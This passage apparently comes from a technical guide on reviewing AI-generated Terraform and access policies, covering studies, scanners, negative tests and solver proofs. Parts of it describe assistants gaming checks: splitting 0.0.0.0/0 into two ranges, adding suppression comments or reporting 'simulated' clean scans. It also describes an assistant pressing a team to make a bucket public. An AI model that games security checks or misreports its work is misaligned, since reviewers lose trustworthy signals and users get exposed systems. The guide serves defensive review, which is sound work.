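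The Terraform files offer a rough check, since Shaw considers their counts the most reliable. The generated Terraform files had a density of 4.60, 1.7 times the 2.75 of the human ones. The generated files were also about ten times as large, which should have lowered their density, so a comparison at equal size would probably show a wider gap. The generated files probably had more findings per resource, but the exact multiple is uncertain.

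A scanner reports any broken rule, whether it concerns an open port, missing logs or a label, so a finding does not necessarily mean that the file can be exploited. Trivy and KICS, which rate severity, put half of their findings in the lowest two levels and 18% in the highest two. Checkov's findings had no severity rating. About 70% of all findings fitted none of Shaw's categories. Among the rest, networking was the largest category, with 4,554 findings, followed by identity and access management with 2,849.

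Many of the generated files would also have needed repairs before deployment. Between 27% and 35% of files from the leading models passed validation, compared with fewer than 10% from the small models. An open port in a file that Terraform rejects exposes nothing until someone fixes the other errors. Shaw found no relationship between how often a model's files passed validation and how many findings they had, although 12 configurations are too few to rule one out.

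Three cloud-security practitioners judged whether the scenarios posed a meaningful security decision, and they agreed barely more than chance would predict (0.059 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The study is a preprint, and one of the tested models wrote the scenarios. But Shaw published the prompts, generated files and scanner output, which Chauhan needed to find the mistake.

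### Why published rates differ so much

The figures for generated code in this section run from about 6% to 40%:

| What the researchers examined | Share with a weakness |
|---|---|
| Copilot's outputs in security-relevant scenarios (2022) | about 40% |
| Short tasks with a secure and an insecure solution, 18 models (October 2026) | 38% |
| Published files that credit an AI tool (collected in 2024) | about 12% |
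| Python functions generated from descriptions (2026 study, mostly older models) | 5.7% to 8.0% |
| Java functions generated from descriptions (same study) | 6.1% to 19.6% |

These figures mostly measure different things. The first two come from tasks chosen because a security mistake was possible, while the others include a lot of code that has little to do with security. A function that sorts a list, for example, is very unlikely to contain an SQL injection. The rate also depends on the model and the prompt, as the scenarios that requested an open port show. In Veracode's latest round, failure rates on the same tasks ranged from 27% to 56% across models.

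The detector can change the rate without any change in the code. Let *p* be the true share of insecure files, *s* the share of those that the scanner catches, and *f* the share of secure files that it wrongly reports. The measured rate is:

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose 20% of files are insecure. A scanner that catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the secure files would flag 12% + 4% = 16% of all files. One that catches 95% and wrongly flags 20% would flag 19% + 16% = 35%. Scanners are likely to both miss insecure access rules and flag secure ones, because they usually don't know who is supposed to have access.

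The reported rate depends just as much on whether researchers count rules or files. Suppose each file contains ten access rules, and each rule has an independent 5% chance of being insecure. Then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of files would contain at least one insecure rule. Researchers could accurately report that 5% of the rules or about 40% of the files are insecure.

Raw totals can mislead even more. Phi-3, the smallest model in Shaw's benchmark, had the fewest findings, but it produced almost no infrastructure to scan and had the most findings per resource of the twelve models.

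### A starting estimate for a reviewer

No study described here measures how often a generated access rule permits something its requirement forbids, which is the figure a reviewer most needs. The closest substitute is Veracode's failure rate of 38%, or 27% for the best models, because it comes from current models and each task isolates one decision that the programmer left to the model. A reviewer could therefore start by assuming that about one in three such decisions is wrong. This assumption is a judgement based on application code, and particular kinds of decision can be far from the average, as the gap between 13% for log injection and 87% for cryptography shows.

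The one-in-three estimate applies to each decision, so the chance of at least one error rises quickly over a whole file. If a configuration leaves five security decisions to the model and the errors are independent, that chance is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%. Real errors tend to cluster, because one missing fact can cause errors in several rules, so the true figure is probably lower, but it is still high enough that a reviewer should expect to find an error.

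For routine code that rarely involves security, a rate of 5% to 20% per function or file is more realistic. A team that knows how many findings its scanners usually report in its engineers' own files can use Shaw's ratios to estimate the number in generated files of the same size. It might expect about twice as many, and possibly more in very short files.

A team can soon replace these figures with its own by recording how many security decisions each generated change contains and how many the reviewer corrects. If reviewers correct 5 of the first 50 decisions, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 21%. The estimate includes only the errors that reviewers noticed, so the true rate may be higher.

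## Stating the requirement and asking for a secure configuration

A reviewer has to compare a generated file with its requirement. If nobody has written the requirement down, the reviewer has to infer it from the file, so the two will always match, and the reviewer can judge only whether the file looks reasonable. A rule that lets accountants delete invoices looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know that the company must keep the invoices. Review therefore starts with a statement of who may do what, written before the file is generated.

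A written requirement also helps when the assistant defends an insecure recommendation. *The VibeSec reckoning*, from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a team whose assistant recommended making a storage bucket public. When the team objected, the assistant answered that every company does it, and it offered a private alternative only after the team firmly refused. Someone with no written rule against public access might have given in.

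### A template for the requirement

The template below has six headings. The last column fills them in for the invoice bucket from the first section.

| Heading | Question | Answer for the invoice store |
|---|---|---|
| Callers | Which people and programs may use it? | The reporting program, two accountants, and the deployment account that runs Terraform |
| Actions | What may each of them do? | The program may read, add and replace invoices. The accountants may read them. The deployment account may change the bucket's settings but not open its files. Nobody may delete an invoice |
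| Resources | On which files, tables or machines? | Every file in `example-invoices` outside the `payroll` folder, which has its own requirement |
| Network paths | From where? | The program connects from the company's private cloud network, and the accountants from the office range, `203.0.113.0/24` |
| Data protection | How sensitive are the data, and what protects them? | Invoices contain bank details. Encrypt stored files and all connections, keep replaced versions for 90 days, and log every read |
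| Refusals | Which requests must fail? | The program opens a payroll file or deletes an invoice. An accountant replaces an invoice, or reads one from outside the office. Anyone connects without encryption or without logging in |

The "Actions" row settles two points that the original request left open: "write" includes replacing an invoice but not deleting one.

The last row is worth writing even though it is strictly redundant, because the system should refuse everything that the other rows don't allow. It gives a tester specific requests to try, and it often exposes disagreements among the people who agreed to the other rows. For example, an accountant who works from home on Fridays will object to the office-only rule before deployment.

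Sometimes nobody knows an answer yet. The request should then tell the assistant to leave a visible gap instead of choosing a value. In Terraform, a variable with no default does this:

```hcl
variable "office_range" {
  type        = string
  description = "Office address range. Ask the network team."
}
```

Terraform will not go ahead until someone supplies the range.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (2026) likewise advises clearly defining the requirements and desired outcome when asking for a whole feature in a single prompt. For larger tasks, it suggests a series of prompts, with planning and testing at each stage. It also recommends more review, testing and approval as the risk rises, so a prototype without sensitive data needs less than a login system. The invoice store handles bank details, so it needs close to the strictest checks.

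### Adding the word "secure"

A quicker approach is to skip the template and ask for "secure" code. Firouzi and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They collected 89 insecure patterns from real files for Ansible and Puppet, another infrastructure-as-code tool. For each pattern, they wrote a request that invited the model to reproduce it but didn't mention that it was insecure. They then repeated the experiment with the word "secure" added.

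| Output | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, asked for "secure" code | Gemini | Gemini, asked for "secure" code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 7% | 17% | 7% | 8% |
| Insecure, with a warning | 17% | about 39% | 37% | about 58% |
| Insecure, without a warning | 75% | 44% | 56% | 34% |

(The figures marked "about" are the remainders after subtracting the published shares from 100%. One summary sentence in the paper gives the best secure rate as 19% instead of 17%.)

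The extra word produced many more warnings but barely increased the amount of secure code. The warnings appear in the conversation, and the tool deploys only the file, so they help only if someone reads them.

One of the requests included an existing Ansible file that turned off signature checks on downloaded software, and asked for "secure code" to start two services. ChatGPT's answer left the checks off and gave no warning. The word "secure" may have had so little effect because it was vague, while the insecure setting in the file was specific.

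Both models are now several generations old. The requests were also leading, so the 7% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary requests produce secure files. In some cases, a model had to depart from the user's request to produce a secure file. The experiment is better evidence about conflicting instructions, so users should check a request and any attached files for insecure details before sending it.

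### Asking for specific protections

*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilhao and Kreutz, 2026) tested how much more a detailed request achieves. The researchers gave seven models 17 AWS scenarios involving storage buckets, encryption keys and private networks. Three were large commercial models (Claude Opus 4, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and four were smaller open models that an organisation can run itself.

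Each scenario came with three levels of security detail:

- **None.** The prompt described only the task.
- **General guidance.** The prompt also asked for encryption, blocks on public access, and TLS.
- **Named rules.** The prompt listed individual Checkov and Trivy rules by their identifiers, along with the settings each one required.

Half the prompts also included an example of a compliant configuration. Each model made five attempts at each combination, producing 17 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 510 files, or 170 at each level of detail. Vargas and colleagues discarded files that failed Terraform's validator and ran both scanners on the rest. A file passed Checkov if it broke none of the AWS rules, and passed Trivy if it had no findings of medium severity or above.

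| Model | Trivy passes: none | General guidance | Named rules | Checkov passes: none | General guidance | Named rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4 | 102 | 124 of 134 | 0 | 4 | 31 of 134 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 78 | 84 of 106 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 51 | 24 of 146 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 146 |
| WizardCoder-33B | 0 | 1 | 1 of 121 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 121 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0 | 2 | 6 of 82 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 82 |

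The remaining two models, CodeLlama-13B and Magicoder-7B, produced too few valid files for a useful comparison.

When the prompt gave no security detail, almost no configurations passed either scanner. For Claude, most of the improvement on Trivy came from the general guidance, which names three protections and so is already far more specific than the word "secure". On Checkov, most of the improvement came from the named rules. The example configuration hardly affected security at any level.

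Detailed prompts can also make files less likely to work. Gemini produced 150 valid files without security detail but only 106 with the named rules. If invalid files count as failures, Gemini passed Trivy in 84 of 170 attempts (49%) with the named rules, rather than the 79% that the table implies. Claude's pass rate falls from 93% to 73% on the same basis.

Models that wrote valid files more often did not necessarily write more secure ones. WizardCoder wrote valid files 77.8% of the time, nearly as often as Gemini, yet none of its 397 valid files passed Checkov at any level. GPT-5.4 had the highest validity rate, 85.3%, but did much worse than Claude on both scanners.

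### Why GPT-5.4 did worse with more detail

Trivy passed 51 of GPT-5.4's 141 valid files (36%) when the prompt gave general guidance, but only 24 of 146 (16%) when it named the rules. According to Vargas and colleagues, the longer prompts led the model to add more elaborate protections, particularly activity logs encrypted with a dedicated key. These created chains of references between resources that Trivy could not fully resolve, so it marked the files down. Twenty of the passes came from three simple storage scenarios.

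Some of GPT-5.4's other files never reached the scanners because the key and the log referred to each other. Terraform rejects such loops because it can't create either resource first. Vargas and colleagues consider the intended protection sound but think the model connected the parts incorrectly.

If they are right, part of the fall reflects the limits of the scanner, and GPT-5.4's files may not have become less secure. The study has no separate test to settle this. Each added protection brings new resources and references, which the reviewer also needs to check.

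### What the pass rates measure

The most detailed prompts listed the rules that the scanners then applied. Claude's improvement therefore shows that it can follow a specific security instruction, but not that it would have thought of the protections itself or that the files had no faults outside the listed rules.

A Checkov failure may also mean very little. Files most often broke a rule that requires a bucket to send notifications when its contents change (583 failures), followed by a rule that requires the contents to be copied to another region (534 failures). In this study, a private, encrypted bucket fails Checkov if it lacks either the notifications or the copies. If a company must keep its data in one country, copying the data to a region in another country could violate that requirement.

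The scenarios also provide little evidence about access permissions, because Vargas and colleagues leave AWS's identity and access management service, which handles permission policies, to future work. The most relevant failures were in the network scenarios. In one, a private network with two subnets, only 3 of Claude's 8 valid files passed Trivy with the named rules, because models kept leaving out traffic logs and restrictions on the default security group.

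Vargas and colleagues also scored one kind of caution as an error. They ran Terraform's preview step, which works out what a file would create, on the valid files, and 346 of the 413 failures occurred because the file declared a variable without a value. Many of these omissions were probably careless, since the example configuration made them more common. But the scoring also penalises the deliberate gap recommended above, which encourages guessing.

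### Returning the findings to the model

Vargas and colleagues then gave the models the scanners' output and had them rewrite their files once. The "before" figures below cover all three levels of detail.

| Model | Trivy, before | Trivy, after | Checkov, before | Checkov, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 56.8% | 49.7% | 8.5% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 39.0% | 0.5% | 10.0% |
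| GPT-5.4 | 17.7% | 61.4% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| WizardCoder-33B | 0.5% | 42.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.4 and WizardCoder improved greatly on Trivy's checks. Vargas and colleagues suggest that Trivy's findings are easy to act on because they name the affected resource and the severity, while many Checkov rules require new resources or a different design.

Vargas and colleagues didn't send back files that had already passed both scanners for revision, so the two columns for each scanner cover different sets of files. They say this explains the apparent declines for Claude and Gemini, but their figures don't support that explanation for Gemini. Only about 2 of Gemini's 401 files had passed Checkov, so no more than that could have passed both scanners, and removing so few files can't lower the Trivy rate by nearly 4 points. Some revisions may have removed an existing protection. The paper also gives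 two conflicting accounts of which outputs were selected for revision.

WizardCoder's 42.1% is only 72 files, because it had 397 valid files before the revision and 171 afterwards. All 397 had Checkov findings, so if the researchers sent all of them back, more than half of the rewritten files no longer passed the validator. A team that uses this kind of loop should rerun every check after each revision, including the ones the file passed earlier.

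Feedback from a trial deployment can also help. Khan and colleagues built a system in which several instances of a model plan, write and repair Terraform files, using errors from a validator, policy checks and deployment in a test environment. They tested it on IaC-Eval, the benchmark from which Vargas and colleagues took their scenarios. GPT-5 scored 54.90 with retrieved examples, 74.02 with the full system, and 56.93 with the system but no deployment feedback. The benchmark measures whether a file builds what the task described, but not whether it blocks every other use.

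### When satisfying the rule becomes the goal

A feedback loop asks the model to make a finding disappear, and there is often more than one way to do that. Suppose a scanner reports any SSH rule whose source is `0.0.0.0/0`, and the assistant responds with this:

```yaml
- proto: tcp
  ports: [22]
  cidr_ip:
    - 0.0.0.0/1
    - 128.0.0.0/1
```

Each range covers half of the IPv4 addresses, so together they admit all of them. A scanner that searches only for `0.0.0.0/0` would now pass the file. A model is more likely to pick a single range that is too wide, such as `203.0.0.0/16`, but that would also remove the finding while still letting outsiders connect. The clean scan also makes the file look better than before.

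The same thing can happen without any intent to evade the rule. An assistant told to satisfy the notification rule can send notifications to an address that nobody reads, and one told to turn on logging can create a log that nobody can access.

Writing requirements as outcomes makes it harder for an assistant to pass a check without meeting the requirement. For example, "Only addresses in `203.0.113.0/24` can open port 22" specifies how the system must behave, rather than just a result in a report, as "pass the SSH rule" does. A team can also withhold from the assistant a few of the tests that check whether outside addresses are refused. If the assistant never sees which addresses those tests use, it can't write a file that blocks only those addresses.

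### Approved modules

A team can take many of these decisions away from the assistant by giving it a module that its security staff have already reviewed:

```hcl
module "invoices" {
  source  = "./modules/private-bucket"
  name    = "example-invoices"
  readers = [var.reporter_role, var.accountant_role]
  writers = [var.reporter_role]
}
```

The module encrypts the bucket, blocks public access and retains old versions. The assistant supplies only the name and the two lists, so the reviewer can concentrate on those. This works only if the assistant can't change the module or bypass it by declaring an ordinary bucket elsewhere, and the reviewer should check for both.

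The module can't check whether each entry in `writers` should be there, so a wrong one is still possible. A mistake inside the module affects every bucket built from it, but one correction fixes them all once each project deploys the new version.

There is little direct evidence of how much approved modules help. Vargas and colleagues propose testing AWS's official modules but have not yet done so. The system by Khan and colleagues reuses fragments that have passed its checks, but the published comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this reuse on security. The main argument for modules is that they leave fewer decisions to the model.

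### Standing instruction files

Most coding assistants can read a file of instructions that applies to every request in a project. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) publishes a guide to writing these files, with sample text to adapt. The sample text includes instructions to follow least privilege, keep passwords out of code, restrict access in infrastructure code, and write negative tests for functions that matter to security.

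The guide recommends short, specific instructions and warns against copying the whole sample, because irrelevant rules can lead the assistant to add unnecessary or even incorrect code to prevent attacks that can't happen. The guide also advises against telling the assistant to act as a security expert, because some experiments found that this often doesn't help or makes results worse.

The sample text is less convincing where it tells the assistant to "run or simulate" scanning tools and to revise the code until it passes "all simulated scans". A simulated scan is only the model's prediction of what a scanner would report. The assistant can satisfy the instruction by predicting a clean result, and a reader may mistake that prediction for a real scan. A team that adopts the text should delete "or simulate" and ask for the scanner's actual output.

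OpenSSF bases its recommendations on expert opinion and published research, and invites people to experiment. Balter and Wheeler (2025) write in *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions* that better prompts make a difference but that assistants will still make mistakes. Thoughtworks adds that an assistant can ignore or misread an instruction, so a rule that must always hold also needs an automatic check that blocks any change that breaks it.

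For the invoice store, a standing file is a good place for rules that apply to the whole company, such as "never make a bucket public" and "leave unknown values blank". The encryption and version settings belong in the module. The callers, their actions and the excluded payroll folder are specific to this bucket, so they go in the request. The list of refusals also goes in the request, and whoever will test the result gets a separate copy.

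The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that models tend to agree with their users, and recommends questions that don't suggest a preferred answer. For a follow-up question about the generated file, "Which callers can read an invoice under this policy?" is therefore better than "This is private now, isn't it?" The answer to the first question is a list, which the reviewer can compare with the first row of the template and then test.

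## Automated checks: validators, scanners, tests and proofs

Once a requirement is written down, a reviewer can use programs to do much of the work of comparing the configuration file with it. The fastest checks come first, because a reviewer can't test a file that doesn't parse and has to rerun every check whenever the file changes.

Suppose a job (a program that runs on a schedule) has to read the files under `reports/2026/`, meaning the `2026` folder of a bucket named `reports`. It needs no other access. The same AWS account also has a bucket named `reports-payroll`. An assistant writes this Terraform code:

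```hcl
resource "aws_iam_role_policy" "reports_job" {
  role = aws_iam_role.reports_job.id
  policy = jsonencode({
    Version = "2012-10-17"
    Statement = [{
      Effect   = "Allow"
      Action   = "s3:GetObject"
      Resource = "arn:aws:s3:::reports*"
    }]
  })
}
```

The asterisk matches the slash between a bucket name and a file name too. The policy therefore covers `reports/2026/january.csv`, which the job needs, but also `reports/2025/january.csv` and `reports-payroll/salaries.csv`. The correct resource is `arn:aws:s3:::reports/2026/*`. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) gives a very similar example, in which a model should let developers read project files but allows `project-*` instead of `project-data/*`.

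A wildcard at the end of a name can be right. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026), by Yeboah-Duako and Datta, presents a tool that deliberately writes such wildcards so that one statement covers a whole directory and any files added later. Whether the wildcard is right depends on where the fixed part of the name ends. If it ends at a slash, the wildcard matches only paths inside that folder.

| Check | What it reads | What a pass establishes |
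|---|---|---|
| Validator | The file and the provider's list of settings | The file is well formed and its settings exist |
| Deployment preview | The file, its input values and the existing system | Terraform can work out which changes to make |
| Scanner | The file or the preview | None of the scanner's rules matched |
| Negative test | The response of a deployed copy | The copy refused that one request |
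| Policy proof | A logical model of the policy and a stated limit | No request in the model exceeds the limit |

### Formatting and validation

`terraform fmt` rewrites a file in a standard layout. This removes spacing differences that would distract someone comparing two versions, but it doesn't make the file safer. Next, `terraform validate` checks the names and types of the settings and whether references between resources point to ones defined in the configuration. It would catch the `subnet` mistake described earlier.

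Terraform accepts the reports policy because it treats the policy as plain text. AWS has a separate policy validator that flags nonexistent actions such as `s3:RemoveObject`, but it accepts `reports*` because a wildcard is legal there.

Fixing a validation error can make a configuration less secure. When Vargas and colleagues tested generated Terraform, most of the validation errors from Claude and GPT-5.4 were references to resources that the models had not declared. If the missing resource is an encryption key, the quickest fix is to delete the reference, which also removes the encryption. Other models used settings that newer versions of Terraform's AWS plug-in no longer accept, and the smallest ones often wrote text that Terraform couldn't parse.

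A failed validation doesn't show that the access rules are wrong, either. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran the official validators on Cedar, OpenFGA and Rego access policies that developers had published on GitHub. Between 41% and 56% failed, depending on the policy language. But in one widely used monitoring platform, all four policy files failed only because a small configuration file was missing. Adding it made them valid without any change to the rules.

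### The deployment preview

`terraform plan` compares the files with the existing system and lists everything Terraform would create, change or destroy. For the reports job, it would show the full text of one new policy. The reviewer can look for changes that nobody requested, such as one that reopens a port an engineer had closed by hand in the console. Terraform also marks anything it has to destroy and recreate, which can mean losing the data in a database.

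In the Vargas study, 19% of the valid files failed at this step, mostly because of the blank variables mentioned earlier. If a blank was deliberate, the reviewer should supply the value and run the preview again. A model's success at one step did not reliably predict its success at the next. GPT-5.4 had the highest share of valid files, but 27% of them failed the preview. CodeLlama-13B rarely wrote a valid file, but only 6% of its valid files failed the preview.

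A preview can succeed even though the deployment later fails, for example because another customer already uses the bucket name. Some values appear only as "known after apply", so nobody can review them in advance. The preview also doesn't compare anything with the requirement, so it displays `reports*` accurately, but the reviewer has to notice the problem.

Running a preview also carries some risk, because Terraform can start other programs while it computes the plan, and an unfamiliar module may contain instructions to do so. The reviewer should read the module first and run the preview with temporary, read-only credentials.

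### How a scanner rule works

A scanner turns a file into a list of resources and their settings. Each rule then selects resources of a certain type and looks for a known bad value, or for a setting that is missing. A simple rule for permission policies might work like this:

1. Find every statement whose effect is `Allow`.
2. Report the statement if its resource is exactly `*`.

This rule catches a policy that opens every bucket in the account, but it misses `reports*`. A stricter rule that reports any resource containing an asterisk would catch `reports*`, but it would also report the correct `reports/2026/*`.

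More rules of this kind would not solve the problem. Suppose a second job needs to read every bucket whose name begins with `reports`, so `reports*` is correct for that job. The scanner returns the same result for both jobs because their policies are identical, so it must be wrong about one of them. A clean scan can't show that a policy grants the intended access, because the file doesn't state which access was intended.

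### Why scanners disagree

On the generated files in Shaw's benchmark, Checkov reported 14,017 findings, KICS 14,033 and Trivy 10,753. Each tool has its own list of rules, so Checkov and KICS may have found different problems despite their similar totals.

Scanners also treat missing settings differently. AWS has encrypted new files in S3 by default since January 2023, so one scanner may flag a bucket without an encryption setting while another accepts it. Scanners differ in how well they follow references from one resource to another, which may explain some of GPT-5.4's poor results with detailed prompts. Checkov, unlike the other two, rates severity only for paying customers.

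Vargas and colleagues compared Checkov and Trivy on 646 valid files that models had written from the most detailed prompts:

| Result | Files |
|---|---|
| Passed both | 36 |
| Passed Trivy only | 205 |
| Passed Checkov only | 0 |
| Failed both | 405 |

They conclude that Checkov is stricter than Trivy, but part of the difference comes from how they defined a pass. A file failed Checkov if it broke any rule, whatever the severity, while Trivy's low-severity findings didn't count. Before a team requires files to "pass the scanner", it has to decide which findings should block a change.

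### Handling findings and suppressions

A finding can be a real fault, a rule that doesn't apply, or a real risk that the organisation chooses to accept. The reviewer fixes the fault. In the other cases, they can suppress the finding, which tells the scanner to stop reporting it. For Checkov, a comment inside the resource does this:

```hcl
resource "aws_s3_bucket" "reports" {
  # checkov:skip=CKV_AWS_144:Reports must stay in one region
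  bucket = "reports"
}
```

Rule CKV_AWS_144 requires a copy of the bucket in another region, which this organisation's requirement forbids. The comment turns off one rule for one bucket and gives a reason that a later reader can check. Turning off the rule for the whole project would also hide findings on buckets that do need a copy. If the organisation is only accepting a risk for now, the comment should name the person responsible and the date they will review it.

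An assistant that has to produce a clean scan can just add comments like this one, so the reviewer should examine every suppression in a change as a security decision.

A team's first scan of an old project may return thousands of findings. Teams often record these as a baseline and block only changes that add new ones. They then need a deadline for working through the old findings, or the baseline will hide them permanently without anyone having decided to ignore them.

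A scan may also have no findings because the scanner couldn't read the file. Most scanners can report how many resources they examined, and that number should roughly match the number in the preview.

### Rules written for one organisation

Part of what a general scanner lacks can be written down as a rule of the team's own. Rego is a language for such rules, and a program called Open Policy Agent evaluates them. This one lists the resources that the reports job may use and reports anything else:

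```rego
package reports

approved := {"arn:aws:s3:::reports/2026/*"}

deny contains msg if {
  some s in input.Statement
  s.Effect == "Allow"
  not s.Resource in approved
  msg := sprintf("%v is not approved", [s.Resource])
}
```

The rule takes the job's policy as input and checks whether the resource in each `Allow` statement is in the approved set. It reports `arn:aws:s3:::reports*`, which isn't in the set, and passes the correct policy.

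The rule still compares text, so it would also report `arn:aws:s3:::reports/2026/january/*`, which is narrower than the requirement and safe, but that only causes some extra work. A more serious gap is that an AWS statement can use `NotResource` instead of `Resource`, which makes the statement apply to everything except the items listed. `s.Resource` then doesn't exist, so Rego can't build the message and the rule reports nothing, even if the policy opens almost every bucket in the account.

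Rego rules therefore need tests too, including tests on policies they should reject. The assistant that wrote the policy is a poor choice to write the rule on its own, because if it misread the requirement, it may repeat the mistake in the approved set.

### Negative tests

Negative tests should run in an isolated environment, such as a separate AWS account with invented data, because if the policy is wrong, the forbidden request will succeed. In production, a test that checks whether a job can read payroll data could then read real payroll records.

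Bucket names normally have to be unique across all AWS customers, so the test copy needs different ones. The new names must preserve the relationship between the old ones. If the copies were called `test-reports` and `test-payroll`, the wildcard in `test-reports*` would not reach the second bucket, and the fault would vanish from the test environment. Here the second copy is called `test-reports-payroll`, and this script runs with the job's credentials:

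```bash
if out=$(aws s3api get-object --bucket test-reports-payroll \
    --key salaries.csv /tmp/out 2>&1); then
  echo "FAIL: the job can read payroll files"
  exit 1
fi
if ! echo "$out" | grep -q "AccessDenied"; then
  echo "FAIL: the request failed for another reason"
  exit 1
fi
echo "PASS"
```

With the generated policy, the script prints the first failure message. It checks the second condition because a mistyped bucket name or a broken connection would also make the request fail, and neither failure would show that the policy works.

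The test also requires `salaries.csv` to exist. S3 returns "AccessDenied" for a missing file when the caller can't list the bucket's contents, and the reports job can't, so the test would pass even if the policy allowed the read. Someone therefore has to put a dummy `salaries.csv` in the bucket and confirm with an administrator's account that it is readable.

Each test rules out only the mistakes that it touches. The next table shows how three versions of the resource would respond to reads by the job:

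| File | `reports*` | `reports/2026*` | `reports/2026/*` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `reports/2026/january.csv` | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| `reports/2025/january.csv` | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| `reports/2026-draft/january.csv` | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| `reports-payroll/salaries.csv` | Allowed | Refused | Refused |

The middle version passes the payroll test but still exposes the drafts. To find that fault, a tester has to think of a folder whose name begins with `2026`. The most useful test requests, like these, usually differ from a permitted request in one respect, such as the year, the bucket or the action. Random requests would be almost useless, because bucket names can contain 38 different characters and a random name begins with `reports` about once in 100 billion tries.

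The test environment may also differ from the real one. If the real payroll bucket has its own policy that blocks the job, the test reports a fault that does no harm at present. If the real job has a second policy that is missing from the test environment, the test can miss access that the job actually has.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

A policy proof covers all the requests in a model at once. It treats each policy as a logical formula that is true for the requests the policy allows and false for the rest. Let *a* be the action and *r* the full name of the resource. The generated policy is:

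G(a, r) = (a is `s3:GetObject`) ∧ (r begins with `arn:aws:s3:::reports`)

The requirement is:

Q(a, r) = (a is `s3:GetObject`) ∧ (r begins with `arn:aws:s3:::reports/2026/`)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". A request that the policy allows and the requirement doesn't is one that makes this formula true:

G(a, r) ∧ ¬Q(a, r)

A solver is a program that searches for values that make a formula true, or proves that none exist. In the input language that most solvers of this kind share, the question looks like this:

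```lisp
(declare-const a String)
(declare-const r String)

; The generated policy allows the request
(assert (= a "s3:GetObject"))
(assert (str.prefixof "arn:aws:s3:::reports" r))

; The requirement does not
(assert (not (and (= a "s3:GetObject")
  (str.prefixof "arn:aws:s3:::reports/2026/" r))))

; The request is for a file, so its name contains a slash
(assert (str.contains r "/"))

(check-sat)
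(get-model)
```

The solver returns `sat`, short for satisfiable, and an example. The example can be any request that fits, so the first one could be for a file from 2025 or a file in a bucket that doesn't exist. Adding a line that excludes names beginning with `arn:aws:s3:::reports/` limits the examples to other buckets. One example is then `arn:aws:s3:::reports-payroll/salaries.csv`. It begins with `arn:aws:s3:::reports`, so *G* is true, but the next character is a hyphen where the requirement has a slash, so *Q* is false.

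After the correction, *G* and *Q* are the same formula. No request can make a formula both true and false, so the solver returns `unsat`. This result is a proof for every possible file name, including those in the drafts folder, which a tester might not have thought to check.

The opposite question, Q ∧ ¬G, asks whether the policy refuses anything the job needs. Together the two answers place a policy in one of four groups:

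| Resource in the policy | Allows too much? | Refuses something needed? | Compared with the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| `reports/2026/*` | No | No | Equivalent |
| `reports*` | Yes | No | More permissive |
| `reports/2026/january/*` | No | Yes | Less permissive |
| `reports/2025/*` | Yes | Yes | Incomparable |

Real policies contain several statements. Vatsa and colleagues translate an AWS policy as "at least one Allow statement matches, and no Deny statement matches", because a Deny overrides an Allow. They used a solver to compare 546 pairs of AWS policies, each an original and a slightly altered copy. The altered copy was more permissive in 302 pairs, less permissive in 48, equivalent in 126 and incomparable in 44. The solver ran out of time on the other 26. The proportions depend on which alterations the researchers made, but they show that a small edit can easily widen access.

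### Tools that do this in practice

Reviewers rarely have to write the formulas themselves. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer makes the comparison, using an internal AWS tool named Zelkova to translate policies into formulas. For the reports job, the reviewer writes the requirement as a second policy that allows only `s3:GetObject` on `arn:aws:s3:::reports/2026/*`, and submits both policies. The check fails if the generated policy allows anything that the second one doesn't, and the result identifies the statement responsible. Other checks in the service test for public access or for specific actions that nobody should be allowed to perform.

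Batfish, an open-source tool, does similar work for networks. It reads the configurations of routers, firewalls and cloud networks and builds a model of where traffic can go. For the SSH rule from the first section, a reviewer could use it to search for any connection to port 22 that starts outside `203.0.113.0/24`. It would find one if the rule allowed `203.0.0.0/16`, a fault that random test addresses almost always miss, or if the rule allowed the whole internet as two ranges to pass a scanner's check.

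A yes-or-no answer doesn't describe everything a policy allows. Vatsa and colleagues' tool, PolicySummarizer, calculates the exact pattern of permitted resources and then uses a language model to shorten it. In one case the exact pattern ran to more than 4,000 characters. The tool measures how closely the short version matches the exact one and discards the short version if the match is too poor. For AWS policies, that measurement covers only names of up to 100 characters, although an S3 file name alone can be about ten times as long.

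Their user study suggests that such descriptions help. Forty-one software engineers and graduate students first read policies as raw JSON, then repeated the tasks with the tool. One policy had several narrow statements and a single broad one that gave access to every bucket. With the tool, all 41 correctly listed what the policy allowed, up from 25 with the JSON. Another task showed two policies that looked different but allowed the same requests. Only 16 people recognised from the JSON that the second policy removed no access, compared with 38 when they used the tool. The study used only two scenarios, and everyone saw the JSON first, so practice probably accounts for some of the gain.

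### What a proof depends on

If someone writes the limit for the reports job as `reports*`, the generated policy passes and the proof is valid. The solver cannot detect that the limit is wrong.

A limit can also be wrong in less obvious ways. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a musician who lets her band members download her new album. If the system records only that a user has the role "band member", the rule admits members of every band. Once this mistake is part of the vocabulary used to write the policies, no later check can find it, because every check uses the same vocabulary. A limit can also be incomplete. AutoCedar, the policy-writing system the paper describes, derives limits only for actions that the requirements mention, so it doesn't check requests for any other action. The formula *Q* avoids this gap because it treats every action except `s3:GetObject`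 as outside the limit.

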